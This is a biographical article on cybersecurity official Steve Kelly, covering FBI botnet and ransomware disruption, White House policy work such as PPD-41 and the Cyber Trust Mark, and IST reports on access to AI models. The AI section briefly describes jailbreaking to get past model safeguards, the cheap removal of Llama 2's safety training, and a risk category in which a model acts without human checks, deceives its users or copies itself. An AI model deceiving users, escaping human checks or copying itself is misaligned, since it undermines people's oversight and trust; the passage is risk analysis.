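# Steve Kelly: from FBI and White House cybersecurity work to the Institute for Security and Technology

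## Kelly's career in outline and his work on cybercrime at the FBI

Steven M. Kelly is an American cybersecurity policy specialist and a former Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent. He worked in the bureau's cyber program for more than two decades, during which he served twice on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, the White House staff that coordinates security policy across federal agencies for the president. In August 2023 he became the first chief trust officer of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit think tank founded in 2017 that brings technologists and policymakers together on security problems. By July 2026 IST listed him as president for technology and strategic stability, and in September 2026 it named him head of its new Perry-Shultz Center.

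Most public information about Kelly's career comes from short biographies that his employers wrote, which give few dates. The months in the table below come mainly from The Org's *Steve Kelly*, an entry in an online business directory. The entry has no named author and its clumsy wording suggests that software wrote it, so the months are best taken as approximate. For two of the FBI posts, the only available date is one when Kelly appeared publicly in the role.

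| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 to December 2001 | Civil engineer (transportation) | URS Corporation |
| December 2001 to July 2023 | Special agent, later supervisory special agent | FBI |
| June 2013 to September 2015 | Director for cybersecurity policy | NSC staff |
| Around February 2016 | Chief of the International Cyber Crime Coordination Cell | FBI |
| In post in November 2019 | Chief of cyber policy | FBI |
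| July 2022 to July 2023 | Special assistant to the president and senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology | NSC staff |
| From August 2023 | Chief trust officer | IST |
| By July 2026 | President for technology and strategic stability | IST |
| From September 2026 | Head of the Perry-Shultz Center | IST |

Kelly was at the FBI from December 2001 to July 2023, a total of 21 years and seven months. His staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), *Steven M. Kelly*, gives this as nearly 22 years, and the McCrary Institute, a cyber policy centre at Auburn University where he is a senior fellow, gives it as over 21. IST's *IST announces Steve Kelly as its first Chief Trust Officer* (2023) credits him with more than 22 years of experience. That is slightly longer than his FBI service, but the phrase covers a list of fields and may be imprecise.

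Sources disagree on when Kelly retired from the FBI, but summer 2023 fits best. IST already called him a retired agent on 7 August 2023, and the McCrary Institute's biography ties his retirement to his move from the White House to IST. Kelly said in 2024 that he retired at the end of 2023. The episode notes for that conversation, the McCrary Institute's *Minimizing Cyber Risks*, give the year as 2022. That is probably a mistake, because IIoT Day's *Steven Kelly*, a speaker biography from his second White House tour, still describes him as a special agent on detail from the FBI.

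Little is public about his individual investigations. IST says he worked on cybercrime and counterintelligence cases, in the field and at headquarters, but doesn't name any cases or suspects. It also lists reports and policies he contributed to and adds that many of them are not public.

### The International Cyber Crime Coordination Cell

The FBI project with the clearest link to Kelly is the International Cyber Crime Coordination Cell (IC4), an FBI-led task force that brought together cybercrime investigators from the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The FBI presented IC4 in the 10 February 2016 episode of its podcast *FBI, This Week*. A transcript is available in *Official FBI Podcast* (2016), a repost by the SCARS Institute, a support group for victims of online scams. The presenter, Mollie Halpern, introduced Kelly only as a unit chief. According to The Org,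 he headed the cell.

Kelly described cybercrime as a problem of geography, because criminals can live in any country, send their traffic through equipment in others, and reach victims anywhere with an internet connection. A police force working alone therefore sees only part of the crime and often has no power over the rest.

Kelly also said that the cyber underground had become a services economy, in which criminals sell specialised help to other criminals. He gave the example of a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Someone who wanted to attack a company with a botnet no longer had to build one, he said, because "they can rent one." Arresting one customer leaves the botnet available to other customers, whereas removing the supplier hurts everyone who rents from him. Halpern accordingly said that the cell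 was after the "enablers" of the underground as well as its most significant criminals, and was concentrating on a small number of complex schemes.

IC4 had a European precedent in the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, which Europol, the European Union's police agency, launched in The Hague in 2014, at first as a six-month pilot. The FBI was among the bodies that initiated it, Professional Security reported, and its job, like IC4's, was to coordinate international investigations against top targets such as underground forums and banking malware. The task force continued beyond the pilot, and its partners from outside the EU included Australia, the United Kingdom and four US agencies, among them the FBI, according to Europol (2022).

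It is unclear what became of IC4. At the time of the podcast, the cell was still working out how to pursue its targets, so the podcast named none and reported no results. The European task force had many of the same members and may have taken over some of IC4's work, but that is a guess.

### Chief of cyber policy

By November 2019 Kelly was the FBI's chief of cyber policy and was dealing with a domestic coordination problem. At a discussion on 22 November at George Mason University's National Security Institute, he talked about how federal agencies deal with companies at risk of attack. FCW's *With U.S. cyber policy, clear lanes still hard to come by* (2019) reported his remarks and is one of the few independent records of his FBI career.

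Kelly thought the broad division of labour was "pretty sorted out". He saw weak points in how agencies approached at-risk organisations and in whether the government's information reached anyone fast enough to be useful. During his first White House tour, he had helped develop Presidential Policy Directive 41, which set out each agency's role in a major cyber incident in 2016. Asked whether things had become clearer since, he said it was "not so simple", because so many incidents cross jurisdictional lines.

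A company that had just been attacked might call the FBI, which investigates crimes, or the Department of Homeland Security, which helps with the response. FCW noted that neither choice would be strictly wrong. The Defense Department looked after its own contractors. The government had a chart of these responsibilities, which went through at least 75 revisions before the agencies approved it. Jamil Jaffer, the founder of the National Security Institute, complained that every agency could read the details and conclude that it was in charge.

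Kelly also argued that the FBI has a place in national defence, against the view that foreign hacking is a military matter. He reasoned that deterrence requires consequences, and that there can be no consequences until someone establishes who carried out the attack, which takes evidence. That evidence comes from victims, and the FBI works with victims every day. Kelly was speaking for the agency that stood to gain from this argument. It is sound in showing that evidence is necessary for deterrence, but it does not show that evidence is sufficient. A prosecutor can know who carried out an attack and still be unable to bring that person to trial. Kelly's later remarks deal largely with what to do in that situation.

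### From arrests to disruption

He described this in an interview with Frank Cilluffo, host of the McCrary Institute's podcast *Cyber Focus*. The recording is undated, but Kelly said the Federal Communications Commission had voted on a security label for consumer devices about a month earlier. That vote was in March 2024, so the interview took place around April 2024. Kelly had left the FBI by then and said he was not its spokesman. The two men knew each other well, and Cilluffo did not press him hard.

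Kelly said in the McCrary Institute interview that US law enforcement used to operate largely within American borders and reach suspects abroad through foreign police, often with the help of FBI offices in US embassies. That approach works for finding and arresting a person, but it is much less effective against a million infected computers, some in unknown locations, that keep running a criminal's commands during the investigation.

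He dated the change to 2011 and the Coreflood botnet. A 2018 report by a U.S. Department of Justice cyber task force, which IST lists among Kelly's contributions, explains the general method. Infected machines periodically contact a command server for instructions. Investigators can seize that server under criminal law or ask a civil court to order the machines redirected to a server under the court's control. The machines still check in, but they no longer receive instructions from the criminal.

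Kelly said that in the Coreflood case, the Justice Department and the FBI pieced together temporary restraining orders and civil actions, and used them to send the malware a command to go to sleep. Speaking from memory, he thought a million or two machines had been infected. The government was sending instructions to victims' computers, which he called "pretty forward leaning". A sleep command stops the malware from acting but leaves it installed.

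Civil orders did not solve a second problem, which was search warrants. A federal judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district, and investigators had to know where a computer was before they could ask. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, changed this. Kelly summarised it as letting one judge approve a remote search across any and all districts in the country, provided there is jurisdiction. The text that the U.S. Department of Justice printed is narrower. A magistrate judge in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can issue such a warrant in two situations:

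- someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or the data is; or
- the case concerns criminal damage to computers, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

A typical botnet fits the second situation. Before the amendment, agents might have had to file up to 94 applications, one in each district with an infected machine.

Kelly said that the FBI had since carried out operations similar to Coreflood, in some cases to identify victims as well as to switch off malware. He mentioned Chinese espionage involving Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. After most owners had patched their servers, the government had to decide what to do about those that intruders were still using. The text of the rule covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention switching anything off. On the wider question of authority, Kelly cited an opinion, which he did not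 name, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. He took it to mean that the power to investigate crimes includes the power to prevent them, but warned that he was not a lawyer.

Hive was a ransomware group that locked up victims' data and demanded payment for the key. By Kelly's account, law enforcement got inside the system the group used to run its affairs, obtained decryption keys and secretly passed them to victims, who could then recover their files without paying. Secrecy was essential because the group could have closed the leak if it had noticed. CyberScoop's *The FBI's Cynthia Kaiser on how the bureau fights ransomware* (2023) records that the FBI later seized Hive's infrastructure and that the attorney general announced the action on 26 January 2023. Kelly did not claim a part in any of these operations, and he was on the NSC staff when Hive's infrastructure was seized.

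The Justice Department describes its own approach similarly. Kenneth Polite, an assistant attorney general, counted 23 major disruption operations and said the department was preventing crime "not only through arrests". In a statement to a congressional committee, published by the Justice Department, the FBI said it chooses its actions by their effect on security, regardless of who gets the credit. Disruption supplemented arrests but did not replace them. Polite also said that nothing stops a cybercriminal better than 20 years in prison, and Kelly still wanted suspects arrested and flown to the United States.

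### A campaign on the scale of counterterrorism

Cilluffo complained that such operations were still done only one or two at a time. Kelly agreed and wanted the government to do much more. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, to which he had contributed, treated cybercrime as a threat to national security, and ransomware gangs were disrupting major hospital groups. The machine-made transcript does not label speakers, but the line "I think the gloves need to come off" is almost certainly Kelly's, since it continues his train of thought. He argued that if the government had a chance to stop someone from taking a hospital offline, Americans would expect it to act, using intelligence and military authorities if necessary.

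Kelly's model was the global war on terrorism, especially its constant, worldwide pressure on the enemy's people, money and room to operate. Some of that pressure could be psychological. Criminal forums admit newcomers only when existing members vouch for them, and few criminals can carry out every part of a scheme alone. If they start to wonder who is informing on them, the services market that Kelly had described in 2016 works less well. He also wanted more from cloud providers, telecoms and security firms, which see far more of the internet than any agency does and can take some actions that the government would find very difficult. He said that joint operations with them had succeeded, but that it felt as if each had to be invented from scratch, perhaps because success depended on a few people who happened to work well together.

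The biggest obstacle is sovereignty. Rule 41 helps with computers in American judicial districts but does not override foreign law. The 2018 U.S. Department of Justice report acknowledges that other states, including close allies, limit what the United States can do on its own. The United States had extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but some of these let a government refuse to hand over its own citizens, and Russia had been pressing third countries not to hand over Russians. The department argued that patience works. The Maldives expelled the Russian card thief Roman Seleznev after his arrest there in 2014, and he received a 27-year sentence. Spain extradited the alleged creator of the Kelihos botnet in 2018. These were successes, but each depended on the suspect being in a country that would cooperate, so they fall far short of daily pressure all over the world.

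Kelly also did not say which agency would use which powers, or under whose supervision. Jaffer had said in 2019 that companies could not realistically defend themselves against foreign states, but also that nobody wanted the National Security Agency or the military's Cyber Command "standing at the borders of the U.S. internet". Kelly's proposal faces the same difficulty because criminals work through other people's computers, many of them American. The existing safeguards, such as the FBI rule requiring the least intrusive feasible method in a remote search, apply to the police. Kelly took such limits seriously elsewhere in the interview. Asked about artificial intelligence in investigations, he urged caution because a powerful tool used on a seized computer might turn up material outside the scope of the warrant.

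Cilluffo, who seems to be speaking here, added that the comparison with terrorism fails in one respect, because private companies are on the front line of cybercrime. He also raised the safe havens from which many criminals operate. Kelly responded to the point about local partners, saying that some areas have no federal agents nearby and need capable state and local police. He does not address the safe havens in the transcript.

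The FBI has since moved some way in the direction he wanted, though there is no sign that he was the cause. Its 2026 Cyber Strategy commits the bureau to using law enforcement, intelligence and national security authorities together. According to the news site Citizen Portal, all 56 FBI field offices are involved in Operation Riptide, a nationwide campaign against cybercriminals and the services they rely on. Americans lost over $20 billion to cybercrime and online fraud in the previous year, up 26 per cent, according to the same report. That total covers far more than botnets and ransomware, and nobody knows what it would have been without the takedowns.

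## White House work on incident response and device security labels

Kelly's best-documented project from his first tour on the NSC staff, under Barack Obama, is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). From his second tour, under Joe Biden, it is a security label for internet-connected household devices.

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

Obama approved PPD-41 on 26 July 2016. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question that companies and citizens asked too often after an attack: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

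The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) divides the federal response into three concurrent lines of effort, each with a lead agency in a significant incident.

| Line of effort | What it involves | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigating the attack, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt further attacks | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
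| Asset response | Helping the victim protect its systems, fix weaknesses and recover, and working out who else is at risk | Department of Homeland Security, through its National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center |
| Intelligence support | Analysing the wider threat and finding gaps in what agencies know about it | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |

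The victim also has its own work to do, such as keeping the business running, telling customers and dealing with regulators. A hacked federal agency manages that work itself, but when the victim is a company, the government usually has no role in it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) says that, for the victim, these activities "may well be the most important".

Two bodies coordinate the agencies at the national level. The Cyber Response Group deals with policy. According to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), its members generally include senior officials from the State, Treasury, Defense and Justice departments, the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. They consider how to respond and, when they need guidance, send recommendations to a more senior NSC committee.

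A Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles operations and exists only for a particular incident. The Cyber Response Group or the senior NSC committees can order one, and any two agencies that normally attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. One is required when an attack hits critical infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The group cannot command the agencies, because each keeps its own legal authority and control of its own people and equipment. There can therefore still be confusion over who is in charge, which Jamil Jaffer complained about in 2019.

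The government also needed a common way to judge how serious an incident was, especially in the first hours, when who is responsible may be unknown. Its severity scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers unsubstantiated or inconsequential events, and level 5 is an emergency that threatens lives, government stability or wide-scale infrastructure services. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant, meaning they are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or similar interests.

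### The directive in the SolarWinds response

These arrangements were used in the response to the 2020 SolarWinds compromise. Attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the infected updates. The attackers then broke further into far fewer targets, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

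Under the White House annex, any breach of a federal network that qualifies as a "major incident" under federal information security rules is automatically a significant incident under PPD-41. The Justice Department, one of the victims, classified its breach as major in January 2021. The FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already announced the formation of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group in mid-December 2020. CISA had taken over Homeland Security's role in asset response.

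The agencies divided the work as the directive set out. The FBI investigated and looked for victims, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and the intelligence office coordinated intelligence from the spy agencies. Each agency still had the final say on restarting its own systems. In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the White House stood the group down.

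The private security firm FireEye, not the government, discovered the campaign about nine months after the first infected updates went out. PPD-41 could not have helped agencies discover it, because the directive only organises their response to attacks they already know about.

### Kelly's part in PPD-41

Kelly's share of the work on the directive is hard to establish. The Institute for Security and Technology calls him "instrumental" in developing it, but he left the NSC staff ten months before Obama approved it, and the published documents do not list their drafters.

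Given the dates, Kelly could have made a real contribution. IST's biography dates the severity scale to 2015, although the White House released it with the directive in July 2016. The White House fact sheet describes the scale as part of the same policy process. If IST's date is right, that process was probably well under way before Kelly left in September 2015.

Robert Knake, a director at the NSC from 2011 to 2015, also worked on cybersecurity policy there. A speaker biography published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes him as "responsible for developing the Presidential Policy on cybersecurity", which may or may not mean PPD-41. Kelly most likely helped shape the directive early on, and other people finished it.

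### Senior director under Anne Neuberger

Kelly returned to the White House in July 2022 to work for Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. According to his IIoT Day biography, he chaired the Cyber Response Group, the cyber interagency policy committee and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

PPD-41 had set out the role of the Cyber Response Group, and its annex gave the chair to the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, and by 2022 Kelly was chair. The interagency policy committee handled more routine business. In such committees, agencies try to agree on a policy before it goes to their deputy heads. Neither body publishes its discussions, so it is not possible to say what Kelly achieved in either.

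The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers software flaws that a US agency knows about but the software's maker does not. The agency can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign government or investigate a criminal, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including Americans.

In November 2017, the White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police or military work and whether there is another way to get the same result. They also consider the risk to American companies and foreign relations if others learned that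 the government knew about the flaw. A board of agency representatives tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has decided to keep secret.

The main criticism is that the government cannot be sure of keeping such flaws to itself. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, including to British hospitals, using an attack tool stolen from the National Security Agency. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, replied that the government discloses the vast majority of the flaws it finds, and that disclosing all of them would be unilateral disarmament because rival states and criminals would keep collecting theirs.

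Joyce's argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the claim about the vast majority. The rules allow exceptions where an agency has promised secrecy to a private company or foreign partner that supplied the flaw. US intelligence officials later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but they did not say how many it had kept. Kelly held the chair until July of that year.

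Kelly also contributed to the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, according to his IST biography, which doesn't describe his contribution. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a separate White House office, led the work. One of the strategy's main ideas was to move responsibility for security from individual users to companies and agencies that can handle it better. The strategy also promoted security labels for connected devices, and Kelly's role in that effort is much clearer.

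### Finding an agency for the Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for internet-connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors, doorbells and fridges, that meet federal security criteria. The idea predated Kelly's second tour. In the McCrary Institute interview, he said it had come up at the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to propose cyber reforms. Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity then directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop criteria. NIST published its final baseline for consumer devices in September 2022, and the White House held a planning workshop with industry the following month.

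NIST writes standards but does not regulate anyone, so the label still needed an agency to run it. Kelly said that he and his colleagues considered CISA and the Energy Department, the latter because some of the equipment that worried them was in the power sector. They settled on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has authority over wireless devices. Kelly credited Neuberger, who had discussed it with the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel. The NSC staff shared what they had prepared, and the FCC took over from there.

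Kelly described the plan on 19 April 2023 to the Internet of Things Advisory Board, another body that Congress had set up. Friedman (2023) reported his remarks in *White House plans to launch Internet of Things labeling effort in May*. The lead agency, which Kelly did not name, would license a single national mark to approved organisations, which would run the labelling schemes. He expected the program to need money from Congress and to expand later to industrial equipment such as smart meters and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. The White House was also talking to the European Union, Japan and Singapore about recognising one another's labels.

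Kelly predicted that the formal launch would be in late May, but it took place about seven weeks later, on 18 July, at a White House event. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that attended, named Neuberger and Rosenworcel among the speakers, but not Kelly. He left the White House that month for IST.

The labeling program launched as a logo and a plan. The FCC still had to write the rules, which its commissioners approved unanimously in March 2024 and which took effect on 29 August that year (FCC, 2024). Qualifying products can carry the logo and a QR code that links to more detailed security information.

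The IoT Advisory Board's *IoT AB Cybersecurity Subgroup* (2023), a set of slides for the same meeting, shows that the April 2023 plan included a "self-attestation path for qualified manufacturers", which would have let some companies vouch for their own products. The FCC order instead requires an accredited laboratory to test the product before the manufacturer applies to a label administrator, a private organisation that the FCC has approved. Outside testing makes the label more believable, but no product can carry the mark until the laboratories and administrators are ready.

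### Who should be responsible for security

Kelly's case for the label began with passwords. Many devices used to ship with the same default password. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. The standard advice was to change the password after buying the device, but Kelly said in the McCrary Institute interview that anyone who relied on buyers to do this would be disappointed: "it's not going to happen." He wanted every device to come with its own password. The federal criteria include unique and strong default passwords, according to HSToday's *FCC Adopts Voluntary ‘Cyber Trust Mark’ Labeling Rule for IoT Devices*.

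He was right about passwords, but a voluntary label is only a partial solution. It saves buyers a chore after the purchase, but it still depends on them to look for the mark beforehand, because manufacturers otherwise have little reason to join. The R Street Institute, which supported the program, warned that the label would be of limited use if consumers did not understand or value it. Britain took a more direct approach and has banned shared default passwords by law since April 2024. Kelly hoped retailers would help. An online retailer, for example, could list labelled products first, so that even a buyer who had never heard of the mark would tend to end up with a safer device.

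He also argued that people would pay for security. Citing research at Carnegie Mellon University, he said they would "very easily" pay 30 per cent more for cheap devices that were secure. Researchers from CyLab, the university's security institute, presented at the label's launch, according to *Coming Soon* (2023), a note by the law firm Wiley.

Kelly did not name a study. The closest match seems to be a 2023 experiment by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues, two of them professors at Carnegie Mellon. Its 180 online participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy, but the biggest premium was for a privacy feature, cloud storage that did not identify the user. The smallest was for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password and which participants found inconvenient. The experiment supports Kelly's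 general point, but his 30 per cent is better treated as a figure from memory than as an established result.

### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Officials repeatedly expected labelled products soon. In 2024, Nicholas Leiserson, an assistant national cyber director, hoped to see them by the holiday season, Newsday (2024) reported. In December 2024, the FCC conditionally approved 11 label administrators and chose one of them, the testing company UL Solutions, to lead the others. The White House (2025) announced the label's launch in January 2025, a year and a half after the first launch.

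The FCC then paused the program in June 2025. It was concerned that UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China, according to Neenan (2026). Another administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August, and UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. On 13 April 2026, the FCC selected a new lead administrator, the ioXt Alliance, a US nonprofit that certifies connected devices.

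The government has not funded the program either, though Kelly had expected Congress to do so. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the commission does not intend to pay for the program's administration. The administrators are to share the costs among themselves.

IST credits Kelly with helping to bring about the label's "successful launch". That is fair for the July 2023 event, but no labelled product was on sale by early December 2026. The FCC now expects the first ones by late 2027, according to an interview with Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations (Collins, 2026, *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*). In October 2026, Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, hoped they would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

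The FCC has yet to settle some basic rules, including how long a certification should last, and public comments are due by 23 December 2026. A committee of interested parties recommended five years, to spare manufacturers the expense of frequent renewals. FCC staff prefer three, because threats change quickly and an old label could give false reassurance, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a report from the news site Nextgov. Staff have the better argument, since a buyer in a shop can't easily tell that the threats have changed. The commission is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. Geller (2026) noted in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the commission is also asking what should happen when an administrator withdraws, as UL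 Solutions did.

Burkard says laboratories will test the mobile app and cloud services behind each device, as well as the device itself. The program is still limited to consumer products, which leaves out the smart meters and solar inverters that Kelly wanted to add. Failures in that equipment could affect the power grid.

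## AI risk work at the Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced Kelly's appointment as chief trust officer on 7 August 2023. It said he would set up a new effort on the trust, safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI) and help lead some of its other work.

Kelly said he took the post because technology risks had grown beyond data breaches and espionage and "now implicate our very way of life", including essential services, American economic competitiveness and global security. His statement did not mention AI, though most of the IST work clearly linked to him is about it.

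The AI risk work at IST falls mainly under the AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which IST first called the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The initiative published four reports between December 2023 and March 2025, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

Kelly wrote none of the four. Each thanks him and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, for support and guidance, and his IST biography credits him with having "guided" the initiative. He probably supervised the program and advised the authors, and most of the ideas probably came from them and the outside experts they consulted. The first study was also under way before he arrived. IST had spent six months on it by mid-December 2023, so it must have started around June.

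### The 2023 report on access to AI models

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) sets out seven levels of access to AI models, building on earlier work by the researcher Irene Solaiman and others. Brammer considered the usual division into open and closed models too crude, because a developer can release some parts of a model and keep others. The most important part is the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

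| Level | Name | What people outside the developer get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully closed | Nothing |
| 1 | Paper publication | A technical paper about the model |
| 2 | Query API access | Answers from a model that stays on the developer's servers |
| 3 | Modular API access | Answers, plus some information about the model's components or training |
| 4 | Gated downloadable access | A copy of the model, after registering or applying |
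| 5 | Non-gated downloadable access | A copy of the model, with no registration |
| 6 | Fully open access | Every component, free to download |

An API is an interface that lets users or other software send requests to a model. ChatGPT was an example of level 2, and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, was an example of level 6.

Brammer then considered how six risks change as access widens:

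- **Malicious use:** people use a model for fraud, disinformation, repression, attacks on infrastructure or conflict between states.
- **Capability overhang:** a model turns out to have abilities that its developer did not foresee.
- **Compliance failure:** developers or users do not follow safety procedures or the law.
- **Taking the human out of the loop:** a model acts without human checks, deceives its users or even copies itself.
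- **Race to the bottom:** developers cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors.
- **Reinforcing bias:** a model entrenches existing prejudice or inequality.

To rate them, IST staff interviewed experts and surveyed AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities. They also held closed meetings with a working group of AI developers and researchers. Fifteen contributors agreed to be named and others did not. The group debated and revised the ratings over many rounds.

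| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
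| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements, not based on probabilities or estimates of damage. For the risk of taking the human out of the loop, for example, Brammer acknowledges that the group knew of no study that had found such an outcome and gave its best estimate.

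Malicious use is the easiest risk to follow through the levels. Suppose a criminal wants a model to write fraudulent messages. At levels 0 and 1, he would have to build or reconstruct a model himself, which takes a lot of money and skill. At level 2, he can try jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get past the model's safeguards. But the developer still runs the model and can filter his requests, limit their number or cut him off. Level 3 gives him more information about how the model works, which could help him copy it.

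At levels 4 and 5, he has his own copy, so the developer can no longer see what he does with it. Registration at level 4 may reveal who he is, but it is a weak barrier. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began taking requests for access. At level 6, he can change whatever he likes, if he has the resources. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200.

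That experiment is good evidence that safety training doesn't survive the release of a model's weights. It is weaker evidence for a difference between levels 5 and 6, because anyone who can download the weights at level 4 or 5 could do the same thing. The ratings suggest that the biggest change comes when a model leaves the developer's servers, since three of the six risks are low at level 3 and at least medium at level 4.

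Brammer rated bias differently, putting the risk highest at level 2, where millions of people may rely on a model they cannot inspect. Wider access lets outsiders find the bias, but the developer of an open model can't make everyone switch to a corrected version.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), Kelly called the report important groundwork for the debate on openness and said its conclusions pointed to a need for "clear technical mechanisms and policy interventions". The same phrase appears in the report's introduction, so his comment shows little about his own view of open models.

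### The dispute over open models

The main objection to this approach was published on 13 December 2023, the same day as Brammer's report. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, argues for judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond closed models or existing technologies. According to the brief, evidence of such added risk was still quite limited.

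Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the objection into a method. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for instance, but if anyone can find the same information online, the model may add little danger. They proposed six steps for analysing a possible misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
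2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. One of the seven studies was led by Elizabeth Seger, who had contributed to IST's report and whose research Brammer had drawn on. IST's report itself was not among the seven.

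The method supports openness in some cases but not others. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, users could get around the safeguards, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop.

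The objection is partly right about IST's ratings. Brammer compared open models with closed ones, which is half of what the critics wanted, but not with search engines, photo-editing software or existing hacking tools. When discussing technical papers, she considered whether readers could have obtained the same knowledge legitimately elsewhere, but she did not apply that test to her ratings for malicious use. A "high" rating therefore means that an open model is easier to misuse than a closed one, but does not show how much extra harm would result.

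Brammer's strongest point, which Kapoor and colleagues accept, is that developers cannot undo an open release. That is a good reason to assess a model carefully before publishing its weights, even if earlier open models have added little risk.

IST does not seem to have replied to the critics directly. The closest thing to an answer is its *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), published two weeks before Kapoor and colleagues' paper. In it, Reiner said that the benefits of openness were generally well known, while the risks "have remained broad and undefined". This explains why IST rated only risks, but it doesn't address the comparison to existing tools. A decision about releasing a model also has to consider the benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks either.

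In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, took a position close to the critics'. TechFreedom's *NAIAC Public Meeting Comments* (2024) quotes the agency, which advised the government not to put "unduly stricter" limits on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

Developers still have no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries. It proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. This is similar to IST's scale, but it makes the safety of the particular model the deciding factor.

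### Reducing misuse and compliance failures

In June 2024, IST published its next report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024). It divided the life of an AI model into seven stages: collecting data, designing the model, training and evaluating it, deploying it, building applications on it, interacting with users, and monitoring and maintaining it. The report's main recommendation was to match each safeguard to the stage where it would work best.

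Malicious use happens at a late stage, when someone interacts with a finished model, but developers can act against it at much earlier stages. Kangeter's suggestions include incentives for ethical data collection, more secure model designs and human oversight of high-risk applications. He also wanted regulators to ask only for measures that are technically feasible and to update the rules as the technology changes.

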